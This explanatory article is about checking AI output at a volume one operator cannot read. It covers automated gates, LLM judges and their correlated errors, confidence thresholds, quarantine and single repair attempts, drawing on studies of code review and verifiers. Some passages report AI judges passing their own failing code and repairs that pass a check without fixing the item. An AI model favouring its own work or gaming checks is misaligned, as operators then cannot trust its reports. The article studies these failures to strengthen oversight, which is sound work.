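# Checking AI output when one person cannot review it all: automated gates, quarantine, one repair attempt and sampling

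## The problem: more output than one person can read

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write text, computer code and structured data much faster than anyone can read them. A person can read a single chatbot answer and decide whether to believe it, but doesn't have time to read everything a model produces in bulk, such as replies to a shop's customer mail, entries for a reference work, changes to a program or database records made from scanned forms. Some of that output will be wrong, and the wrong parts usually look as fluent as the rest. A common response is to let automated checks decide most cases and have a person review the remainder.

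The *operator* is the one person responsible for the output, who can read only a small share of it. An *item* is one unit of output that the operator's system releases, holds or drops as a whole, such as a reply, an article, a code change or a record. Suppose, for illustration, that the model produces 10,000 items a month and that a careful reading of each takes six minutes. Reading them all would take 1,000 hours, which is the full working month of about six people. If the operator has 30 hours a month, they can read 300 items, or 3% of the total, leaving 9,700 unread.

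An operator who read twice as fast would still cover only 6% of the items. Reading all 10,000 in 30 hours would leave just under eleven seconds for each. The operator could also cut production to 300 items a month and read every one. That may be the right answer for some work, but it gives up 97% of the model's output.

### The path of one item

Say the item is a reply to a customer who asked how long she has to return a coat, and the shop's policy is 30 days. The model writes the reply, which then goes through a *gate*, an automated check that passes or stops an item without a human decision. The gate may be a few lines of ordinary code that compare any number of days in the reply with the policy table, or a second model instructed to look for mistakes. If the reply passes, the system sends it, and the customer is the first person to read it.

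A gate can make two kinds of error. It can let a wrong item through, which is called a *false pass*. This happens if the reply gives 60 days and the gate misses it. The *detection rate*, s, is the share of wrong items that the gate stops, so a gate with s = 0.8 stops 80 of every 100 wrong items and lets the other 20 through. The gate can also stop a correct reply, perhaps because the reply mentions a 14-day delivery time and the code reads that as the return period. The *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of correct items that the gate stops. Correct items normally far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low false alarm rate can stop many of them. If 9,000 of the month's 10,000 items are correct (again an invented figure), a gate with f = 0.05 stops 450 of them, and those alone are more than the operator can read.

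Partly for this reason, a stopped item does not go straight to the operator. The system first makes one *repair attempt*, in which it asks a model to correct the item, usually giving the reason the gate stopped it, and then runs the gate again. The model receives the reply and the mismatch, changes 60 to 30, and the reply passes and goes out. A repair attempt can also do harm. After a false alarm, the model is asked to correct an item that was already right, and may make it worse. A correct item that a repair attempt makes wrong is a *regression*. If the second run of the gate misses it, the customer gets an error that the checking process introduced.

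An item that fails twice goes into *quarantine*, a holding state that keeps it out of use until someone decides on it or it expires. The operator becomes involved only at this stage, reading quarantined items and an *audit sample*. The operator draws this sample at random from the released items to estimate the *release error rate*, the share of released items that are wrong. The same 300 readings must cover both tasks, so an operator who clears 250 quarantined items has 50 readings left for the audit sample.

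### Approving every item, or reading exceptions and a sample

In the older arrangement, a person reads every item and releases only those they think are correct. That reviewer can therefore vouch for each released item. Reviewers still miss some errors, and those are the ones that reach the user.

With gates, quarantine and sampling, an item goes out by default unless something stops it. The operator therefore gives up knowledge of the particular case. If the customer with the coat complains, the operator can tell her only that her reply passed a check and roughly how often passing replies are wrong. Most errors are also discovered late, if at all. The operator finds a wrong reply in the audit sample after the customer has received it, and by then she may have missed the deadline.

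A less obvious loss is that the quarantine contains only items that failed a test somebody thought to write. If the policy table is out of date, every reply that agrees with it passes, and the audit sample is the operator's only planned chance to notice. In exchange, the operator can draw conclusions, with a margin of error, about all the released items. The same 300 readings, used to approve items individually, would cover only 300 items and leave the rest waiting.

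### How real the shortage is: evidence from software

Software development has the best records of what happens to review when writing takes less effort. Programmers propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, a colleague usually reads it before it joins the main code, and sites such as GitHub record the time of each step. AI coding agents, which write and submit whole changes on instruction, have increased the number of pull requests.

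The largest study is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), its version of 14 November 2026 covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, a company that sells engineering departments statistics on their own work, and include code activity, calendar entries and tickets in the task tracker Jira. Chen and Stratton dated each firm's adoption of AI agents from direct measurements of AI use combined with GitHub activity, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, which describes an earlier version. Because firms adopted agents at different times, they could use a method called difference-in-differences, which measures the change at a firm around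 its adoption date and subtracts the change over the same period at firms whose adoption status stayed the same. This removes trends common to all firms, but not the effect of anything else a firm changed in the month it adopted agents.

After adoption, the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Both the wait for a reviewer and the review itself grew by nearly 60%. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. Review labour thus grew somewhat faster than the number of pull requests, but waits still got longer, which suggests that each change also took more work to check. Finished work, counted as resolved Jira tickets, rose by 13.7%, a result they call borderline.

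Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, a software writer, had argued that most teams rubber-stamp the flood of AI code, but withdrew the claim after reading the study. Woodruff still had two reservations, and both seem fair. Firms that pay for engineering statistics are probably more disciplined than most, and the number of bug reports is a poor proxy for the number of outages. Still, the typical firm in the sample seems to have kept human review by accepting delays and moving staff to it. A lone operator has no staff to move, and hiring would help slowly because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code.

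Automated reviewers had taken over little of the work at these firms. In the study's October version, which ran to March 2026, 80% of firms used some form of AI review. But AI agents wrote only 23% of review comments and took part in 10.8% of pull requests, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026).

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about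 84%. Much of the remaining human review was thin. The share of pull requests with a written review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

That is a move from approving every item towards something like gates with partial human reading, and the company made most of it within a year. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one declined slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues point out that growing volume dilutes this share, and that it misses defects nobody has traced or undone. The company knew very little about its release error rate, although it knew its throughput very well.

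Survey respondents also report a shortage of review capacity. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a poll by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. 45% of them named review capacity as the top bottleneck in software delivery. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the poll and has an interest in that answer, so the figure deserves less weight than the logs.

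Of the respondents, 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand. But 58% said they understand the intent of a change without every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Organisations can evidently keep requiring approval of every item after reviewers have started reading less closely. Only 22% said their organisation tracks escaped defects (errors found after release), the closest measure in ordinary software practice to a release error rate.

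Some people in the industry dispute that review is the bottleneck. Octopus Deploy's *Code review isn't your bottleneck, even with AI* proposes counting the changes that have passed review but not reached users. If there are many, something after review is holding up delivery. Octopus Deploy says 92% of teams release in batches and so accumulate such a backlog. The company sells deployment software, and like CodeRabbit, it places the bottleneck at the stage its own product serves. Other evidence is consistent with both views. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that AI tools up to and including autonomous agents raised saved code changes by 180% and releases by 30%. It attributes the difference to human bottlenecks in the process, which could mean review or later steps. Octopus Deploy's objection is a good one about delivery speed,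 but faster deployment would not solve an operator's problem, which is that nobody reads most items.

One-person oversight is common. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests that AI agents wrote for 2,361 popular open-source projects between May and July 2025. In 88.7% of them, one person did all the human work, usually both reviewing the change and editing it. This was manageable for most projects, because the median project had only one or two such pull requests in the three months, but a few projects had a heavy load. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2, a mean raised by a handful of heavy users. Raida told Help Net Security that even in small projects with more than 30 agent-written pull requests, most of those pull requests had one reviewer (*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, 2026).

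Danjou (2026) describes the same position first-hand in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*. Seven Claude sessions run at once, each producing a pull request with tests, but real output is limited to what one person can review and merge. Danjou, whose company builds tools for merging code, would merge routine updates automatically when they pass their checks, spot-check changes that only tidy existing code, and save close reading for changes that alter behaviour or are hard to undo. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the firm's own low-risk changes already ship without human review.

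Fifty pull requests in three months is far fewer than 10,000 items a month. The companies in these studies faced at most two or three times their old volume, and they could move coders to review, let the queue grow, or read less. An operator whose model produces 33 times what one person can read must either produce less or let most items reach users unread. Which errors does the design let through, and can someone who has read 3% of the output find out how many there are?

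## Automated gates: what they stop and what they let through

A gate checks an item against something, such as a required format, a record in a database, the result of running a program, a formal statement, or another model's reading of the same text. It can stop only the errors that this comparison reveals, so the operator needs to know what a pass shows and which wrong items still pass.

### Formats and schemas

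A format or schema check tests whether an item has the required shape, such as whether a customer reply contains an order number or whether the return period is a whole number. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time. Other software can read an item that passes, but the content may still be false. For example, a reply that gives the return period as 60 days can pass even if the correct period is 30 days.

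A well-formed item can also be unusable. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) reports a case from railway signalling in which Claude wrote a test scenario as a database file. The file parsed without errors, but the train simulator rejected it because two checksums were missing.

Their company, Clearsy, also checks such data against formal rules. They extracted 147 rules from the European specifications. Their data allowed them to test 43 of these, and they had written 22 so far. Data that break one of the other 125 can pass unnoticed. When they ran a set of 42 rules on a dataset with planted errors, 28 found no violation and 7 found a violation. The other 7 returned a separate result, NONE, because nothing in the dataset was covered by them.

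That third outcome is worth copying because a check that never ran can easily look like a pass. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the checking software of several AI benchmarks and found that one benchmark counted skipped tests as passes, which spoiled 35 of its 37 tasks.

### Lookups

A lookup compares part of an item with a record. If an article cites a source, the gate can search a library catalogue for the title and author, and so stop references that the model invented. A pass shows that the source exists, but the gate does not check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The gate also raises a false alarm when the catalogue lacks a genuine but obscure source.

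A gate can also compare values, for example by checking the return period in a reply against the policy table. If the table is wrong, the check will be too, and the gate may reject a reply over a difference that doesn't matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in training models. It gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal but don't match when a program compares characters. At least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and most of these differed from the stored answer only in language, formatting or notation.

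### A lookup at scale: Portuguese funding applications

A Portuguese public fund used comparisons of this kind on about 80,000 claims for energy-saving home improvements, such as new windows and solar panels. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, extracted details such as the invoice total and the buyer's name from the supporting documents, which averaged eleven per claim. The software compared these details with what the applicant had entered and marked a match "No Verification Needed" and a mismatch "Manual Check". About 10% of documents were in formats it could not handle, and it referred those to a reviewer as well.

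In a test on 200 applications with about 7,000 fields, 76% of the fields needed no manual check. That 76% includes fields with errors a reviewer could see at a glance, such as a misplaced digit, so it measures saved work more than correctness. Separately, 88% of the outputs were accurate.

Marques and colleagues sorted the errors into four types:

- Minor errors, such as misspellings, wrong capitals and obvious false alerts, which a reviewer can correct at once.
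- Missed errors, where the system failed to detect a real discrepancy. These are false passes, although the study calls them false positives.
- False alarms, where the system reported a discrepancy that did not exist.
- Reading errors, where the model could not read or process a file.

Most errors were minor or easy to spot, and missed errors and reading errors were rare. These results are encouraging but don't establish a high detection rate. Applicants presumably fill in most fields correctly, so even a gate that passed everything would miss errors in only a small share of fields. Calculating s requires dividing by the number of fields with a real discrepancy.

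Reviewers became about 20% more productive, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. The developers kept false alarms low because each one creates manual work, though this usually means missing some real problems. Those misses were less risky for them than for a lone operator because human reviewers still made every decision. Some reviewers still lost confidence in the tool after a few false alerts.

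### Running the item: tests

If the item is a program, the gate can run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A pass shows only that the program works on those inputs, so how many errors can still get through depends on the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, in which increasing the number of tests 80-fold lowered measured success rates by up to 19% to 29%. But more tests are not always better. On another set of exercises, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests and failed an extended set turned out to be wrong.

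An operator who cannot read 10,000 items probably cannot write tests for them either, and will want a model to write them. Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks and asked them to write programs that would accept every valid solution and reject the rest. They ran these gates on 4,993 hidden cases. Every model's gates were better at stopping wrong solutions than at passing correct ones. The best gates overall, written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stopped 94.6% of the wrong solutions but also 32.6% of the correct ones.

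Most of the false alarms came from gates that rejected every solution to their task. One such gate, for a bank's customer service, rejected all nine valid solutions because the model had left a harmless query, which the task allowed, off the list of permitted actions. The model had never checked that a complete, valid solution would pass. An operator can avoid much of this by first running the gate on a few items known to be correct, preferably ones that reach the right result in different ways.

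### Proof checkers and solvers

Proof checkers are the strictest gates. Lean, the one most used in AI research, verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language, much as a solver can determine whether a set of data satisfies a formal rule. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its axioms, unless Lean itself has a bug. But a person or model must first translate the problem from ordinary language, and Lean does not check that translation.

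In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for bad translations in five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their automated checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections, and 398 of these came with a mechanical certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample. Many of the other warnings may be harmless, and the versions overlap, so the counts do not give an error rate.

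One translation of a math problem into Lean kept an inequality but dropped the instruction to determine when the two sides are equal. Another contained contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion can be proved. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 2 − 3 = 0, which silently changed the meaning of several problems. In one collection, a problem already had two variables swapped before anyone translated it.

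The checker also failed, because a bug in older versions of Lean let a command report success without a verified proof. At least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but the translation problem has no such fix. Anyone who relies on machine-checked mathematics, including the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026, still has to read the statements, which are much shorter than the proofs.

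### A second model as judge

Customer replies and articles rarely come with a test suite, so they are usually checked by a second language model, which researchers call an *LLM judge*. It can in principle notice any kind of error, including kinds nobody wrote a rule for. A pass means only that this model, with these instructions and this information, found nothing wrong.

Measured error rates vary widely. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, one judge in the review by Gupta and Joshi accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge of legal answers with human raters and found that it accepted about 3% of wrong answers and rejected 15% of correct ones, often because they lacked detail. By contrast, 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models, were wrong answers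 accepted. The operator therefore cannot assume typical error rates and has to measure those of the judge in use.

Some of the variation comes from whether the judge can see the source text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three judges with and without it. With the source, their F1 scores rose from around 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were justified. A judge that checks customer replies about returns, for example, should therefore be given the returns policy.

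A judge can notice an error without the gate stopping the item. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's chatbot, which takes orders for a coffee brand. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, and the gate stopped none of those conversations. Yet in a larger set of 220, the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125. Its scoring form had categories for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, but none for a wrong shopping cart or an order placed without confirmation, so the judge filed nearly all such problems under brand voice. The gate ignored those scores anyway, because its developers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed conditions. The numbers are small and come from one product, but they show why s has to describe the whole gate as installed, since the judge alone would have looked much better.

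Several studies have found that AI judges favour their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether programs had passed particular tests, where the true result was known. When a program had failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to call it a pass if GPT-5 had written it than if an unrelated model had. For most of the other judges, the ratio was between 1 and about 2. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the tests overall, so the factor of 20 multiplies a small error rate. The tests GPT-5's programs failed were also probably harder than those the unrelated models' programs failed. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists after controlling for difficulty, and that a panel of judges reduces it but doesn't remove it.

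Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, think most of the measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty about hard questions. They repeated four earlier studies in which a judge chose between two answers, and replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often chose the replacement too. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The judges were mostly older models choosing between pairs of answers, so the result doesn't show how large the bias is in a gate that accepts or rejects single items.

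Under either explanation, a model that has just got an item wrong is a poor judge of it, so the operator has reason not to rely on self-checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking by a model from a different family improved results most and self-checking least. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

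### The release error rate after one gate

Let p be the share of items that the model gets wrong. Of all the items it produces, a share p(1 − s) is wrong and passes the gate, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is correct and passes. The release error rate is the wrong part divided by everything that passes:

release error rate = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In the illustrative batch of 10,000 items, 10% are wrong (p), and the gate stops 80% of the wrong items (s) and 5% of the correct ones (f). Of the 1,000 wrong items, it stops 800 and releases 200. Of the 9,000 correct items, it stops 450 and releases 8,550. Users therefore receive 8,750 items, of which 200, or 2.3%, are wrong. The gate stops 1,250 items in total, of which 450, or 36%, are correct.

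With f fixed at 5%, the release error rate depends on p and s as follows:

| Share generated wrong (p) | s = 50% | s = 80% | s = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 2.2% |

A model that gets 30% of items wrong needs a gate with s = 95% to match the release error rate of a model that gets 10% wrong and has a gate with s = 80%. Improving the model can therefore lower the release error rate as much as improving the gate. False alarms have little effect on this rate. If f rises from 5% to 20%, the release error rate rises only from 2.3% to 2.7%, but the gate now stops 2,600 items. A gate that stops correct and wrong items equally often (s = f) leaves the release error rate at p and only discards output.

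The next table applies the formula to measured rates, again with 10,000 items and p = 10%. The rates come from different tasks, so the table compares kinds of gate behaviour and doesn't rank the gates.

| Gate | s | f | Wrong items released | Release error rate | Items stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative gate | 80% | 5% | 200 | 2.3% | 1,250 |
| Judge of maths answers (Gupta and Joshi) | 66.4% | 16.2% | 336 | 4.3% | 2,122 |
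| Judge of legal answers (*Beyond Case Law*) | 96.8% | 15% | 32 | 0.4% | 2,318 |
| Gates written by GPT-6 Astra (Yin and colleagues) | 94.6% | 32.6% | 54 | 0.9% | 3,880 |

All of the gates stop far more than the 300 items the operator can read. The two with the lowest release error rates stop the most.

### Why a second gate adds less than it seems

Adding a second gate and releasing only what passes both can lower the error rate, but the second gate may miss many of the same errors as the first. If each gate has s = 80% and they miss errors independently, the second stops 80% of the 200 wrong items that passed the first. That leaves 40, or 4% of the original 1,000. If the second gate catches only 40% of the 200 because they are hard for both gates to detect, 120 get through, or 12%.

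With a false-alarm rate of f = 5%, the second gate stops another 428 correct items. In the dependent case it catches 80 more errors, so it stops more than five correct items for each additional error caught. The release error rate falls from 2.3% to 1.5%. If the gates were independent, it would fall to 0.5%.

Measurements of model judges look much more like the dependent case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had ten judges choose the better of two answers and found an average correlation of ρ = 0.21 between their errors. A panel of n judges carries about as much information as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. Three stronger judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but with ρ = 0.56 they were equivalent to only 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as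 independence predicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar loss. All nine of its judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set.

Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are individually accurate. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, strong judges from different companies were about as correlated as strong judges from one company. Using another company's model still makes sense as protection against self-preference, but multiplying the judges' miss rates would wrongly treat their errors as independent.

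A cheap first gate that refers its uncertain cases to an expensive one has the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with Jev, a fast model that returns probabilities and no text. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Combining Jev with an LLM judge gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The arrangement saves money, because the LLM judges cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev, but it removes few additional errors.

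*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models each wrong item as having its own probability of passing a gate, so the items that survive are increasingly those with a high probability. If each gate catches a share s of wrong items, and r is the correlation between two gates' misses on those items, the share that passes both is (1 − s)² + r·s(1 − s). With s = 80% and r = 0.5, that share is 12%. If the probabilities follow a beta distribution, which is a common assumption, a third gate of the same kind would reduce the 12% only to 8.8%, whereas three independent gates would let through 0.8%.

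Some errors may also get past every gate of a given kind. For example, adding more gates that rely on the same out-of-date policy table will not stop replies that agree with it. Han concludes that an operator gains more from a gate that uses different evidence than from another of the same kind. His results come from theory and simulation, but the measurements above are consistent with his conclusion. Adding a lookup in a current database to a model judge is likely to help more than adding a second model judge.

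### Setting a threshold on a judge's score

Many judges return a score, such as a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an item is to be correct, and the gate passes items that score above a threshold the operator sets. Raising the threshold stops more wrong items but also more correct ones, so s and f both depend on the threshold. The score is not a reliable probability, because items that score 0.9 may be correct only 70% of the time. The operator therefore needs labelled examples, which are items that someone has drawn at random from the model's output before it reaches the gate, read, and marked correct or wrong.

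Running the gate on these gives estimates of s and f at each threshold, but wrong items are scarce. If the operator uses a whole month's reading to label 300 items and p = 10%, about 30 of them are wrong. If the gate stops 24 of those 30, the estimate of s is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. In the running example, that interval corresponds to a release error rate between 0.9% and 4.3%.

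Some methods account for this uncertainty by bounding the errors that get through. In *selective prediction*, the gate accepts only the items that score above a threshold and leaves the rest to someone else. The operator sets a limit on the error rate among accepted items, then looks for the lowest threshold that stays within it, since a lower threshold releases more items. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that looks best underestimates the error rate, so the operator can choose the threshold on half of the labelled items and test it on the other half. Suppose 130 of the 150 test items score above the threshold and 3 of those are wrong. The observed error rate is 2.3%, but the rate the operator can defend is 5.9%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

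*Conformal risk control* bounds an average loss. Here the loss is 1 for a false pass, meaning a wrong item that passes the gate, and 0 for any other item. If k of the n labelled items would be false passes at a given threshold, the operator uses the lowest threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) is at most a chosen limit α. The extra 1 counts the next item as a false pass. With n = 300 and α = 2%, at most 5 of the labelled items may be false passes. The chance that the next item is a false pass is then at most 2%, averaged over the labelled sets the operator might have drawn. This is 2% of all items, including those the gate stops. If the gate releases half of them, up to 4% of what users receive could be wrong.

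Both bounds hold only if future items resemble the labelled ones. A new product line, a changed prompt or a new version of the model breaks that condition, and the share of errors caught can then change greatly. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), one judge caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot because they were consistent with the rest of its reasoning.

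Suppose the operator makes a switch like this, and the model's error rate p falls from 10% to 3% while the share of wrong items the gate stops, s, falls from 68% to 17%. The number of wrong items passing the gate then falls from 320 a month to 249. The model makes 70% fewer errors, but users receive only 22% fewer.

This would not be visible in the gate's own statistics. The gate stops a share f + (s − f)p of all items, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a relation of this form to convert between a judge's reported failure rate and the true one. With f = 5%, the stopped share would fall from 11.3% to 5.4%. An operator who still believed s to be 68% would then calculate p = 0.6%, a fifth of the true figure. Only newly labelled items or the audit sample would reveal the mistake. Items that return from a repair attempt are also changed inputs, because a model has rewritten them in response to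 the fault the gate reported.

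## One repair attempt: what it fixes, what it breaks, and why to stop

In the running example, the gate stops 800 wrong items and 450 correct ones a month, far more than the operator can read. One repair attempt on each can fix wrong items, but it can also spoil correct ones or change a wrong item just enough that it passes the gate while still wrong.

### How a repair attempt works

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) describes software tools that repair an item repeatedly until it passes or they reach a set limit. Here the limit is one attempt. The model receives the original task along with the failed item and the gate's finding. For the customer with the coat, the original task includes her question and the returns policy.

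How much the finding should reveal depends on the gate. Giving the model the correct return period does no harm, because copying it from the table is the right repair. Giving it the expected result of a calculation is riskier, because it can then change the number and leave the faulty method in place. *CausalVerify* (2026), which tests models on statistical analyses of cause and effect, passed on only the error message or the fact that the results fell outside the accepted range, without revealing how far off they were or in which direction.

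The model returns either a complete new item or only the corrected part. The pipeline behind *POLAR-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle private data, rewrites only the fields that failed. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a pipeline for exam questions that separates format errors from content errors. If only the file format is broken, the model must not change the wording of the question. If the answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous, the model may revise both the question and the answer, and it receives the textbook chapter again along with the questions already accepted. Ordinary code can enforce these limits by comparing the item before and after the repair.

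The system then has to rerun every check that the change could affect. If the model corrects the number of days but drops the order number, a second lookup in the policy table will not detect the omission. The exam-question pipeline sends a repaired question back to an earlier stage and then through all the later ones.

If the rewrite passes every check, the system releases it in place of the original. If the rewrite fails, the system quarantines the item with both versions and the findings on each. It must not release the original instead, which has already failed the gate.

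It should also count first failures separately from final ones, because repair can hide a model that is getting worse. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after compression on simulated customer-service conversations. One model completed 66.7% of its telecom conversations before compression and 65.4% after, a difference within the noise, but its calls to tools it did not have rose from 649 to 1,646. The score hardly changed because the test allows ten failed calls per conversation and the model usually recovered. Counting only conversations that succeeded with at most two failed calls widened the gap from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

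### What one attempt fixes

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) measured how much successive repairs help. Seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google wrote short Python functions for 164 exercises from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP, a similar set. If a function failed its tests, the model received the exercise, its own code and the error message, and tried again, up to four times. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP.

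The next table shows how much of this came from the first repair. The counts are HumanEval exercises, and the last two columns are calculated from Arimbur's results.

| Model | Failed at first | Fixed by first repair | Fixed by repairs 2–4 | Never fixed | First repair's share of gain, HumanEval | Same, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 10 | 6 | 38 | 63% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 65% | 81% |
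| Llama 4 Scout | 40 | 15 | 8 | 17 | 65% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen3 32B | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 50% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 15 | 1 | 6 | 94% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 | 16 | 12 | 16 | 57% | 73% |

Across all seven models, the first repair fixed 78 of 229 failures on HumanEval, or 34%. Of the failures left before each later attempt, the second repair fixed 14%, the third 12% and the fourth 4%. Nearly half of the original failures (110) remained after all four.

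Success also depended on the kind of error. Over the four rounds, the models fixed about 77% of name errors, where the code refers to something undefined, and about 66% of syntax errors. When the code ran but gave a wrong result, they fixed only about 45% of cases on HumanEval and 63% on MBPP. An undefined name shows where to look, but a failed test gives little indication of which step of the reasoning went wrong.

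A better repair request can help more than a second attempt. Arimbur also tried asking the model to work out what the error meant and what caused it before writing the correction. With that instruction, one repair raised the pass rate of Llama 3.3 70B by 9.8 points, while two repairs with the plain request raised it by 6.7. For Qwen3 32B, the figures were 7.4 and 3.7. The instruction did not help the smallest model in the first round. These were separate runs with somewhat different starting scores, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

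A more important flaw here is that the study used the same tests to decide whether a model should try again and whether it had succeeded. A wrong function that passed them counted as a repair, so the study could not detect false passes. The exercises were also easy, even for these models, which are now a generation or more old. Some of the failures were formatting errors, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning text getting mixed up with its code, which a second try can fix without any better programming.

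One repair attempt fixes less when the work is harder. *CausalVerify* allowed a single repair call for each of 141 failed analyses, and only 14.3% then recovered both the estimate and its standard error (95% confidence interval 8.1% to 21.5%). Repair more often got an analysis to run, as 36 of the 70 that had not run before did so afterward.

There is less evidence on repairing prose. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) took 916 answers that models had written from supplied documents and checked each claim against those documents. The checker marked 3,014 of 7,926 claims for repair. A model proposed rewrites for 1,686 of the marked claims, and 913 rewrites passed the final gate, which is 30% of the claims marked. The system replaced another 459 claims with a passage from the source and deleted the remaining 1,642. This kept 80% of the text, compared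 with 64% when the system deleted every marked claim. Nobody checked how many of the 913 rewrites that passed are true.

Deleting the sentence is a legitimate repair for an article with one unsupported sentence. But if the repair deletes the return period from the reply to the customer with the coat, the reply will pass the gate because it can no longer contradict the policy table, even though it doesn't answer her question. The gate therefore also has to check that the required content is still there.

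### What repair breaks

Regressions are easiest to see when every item has a reference answer, including the items that were right at first. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) had such answers for problems in logic, planning and constraints such as schedules. Four models translated the problems from ordinary language into formal specifications for a solver, a program that works out what follows from a specification.

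Many of the specifications left out a condition or stated the wrong goal, but the solver still accepted them and returned a result. Of 1,495 wrong specifications in one tally, 1,230 (82%) ran without an error. The share was 100% for planning, 88% for logic and 39% for constraint problems. So repair guided only by the solver's error messages did not improve accuracy on logic or planning problems, though it raised accuracy on constraint problems by 10.7 points.

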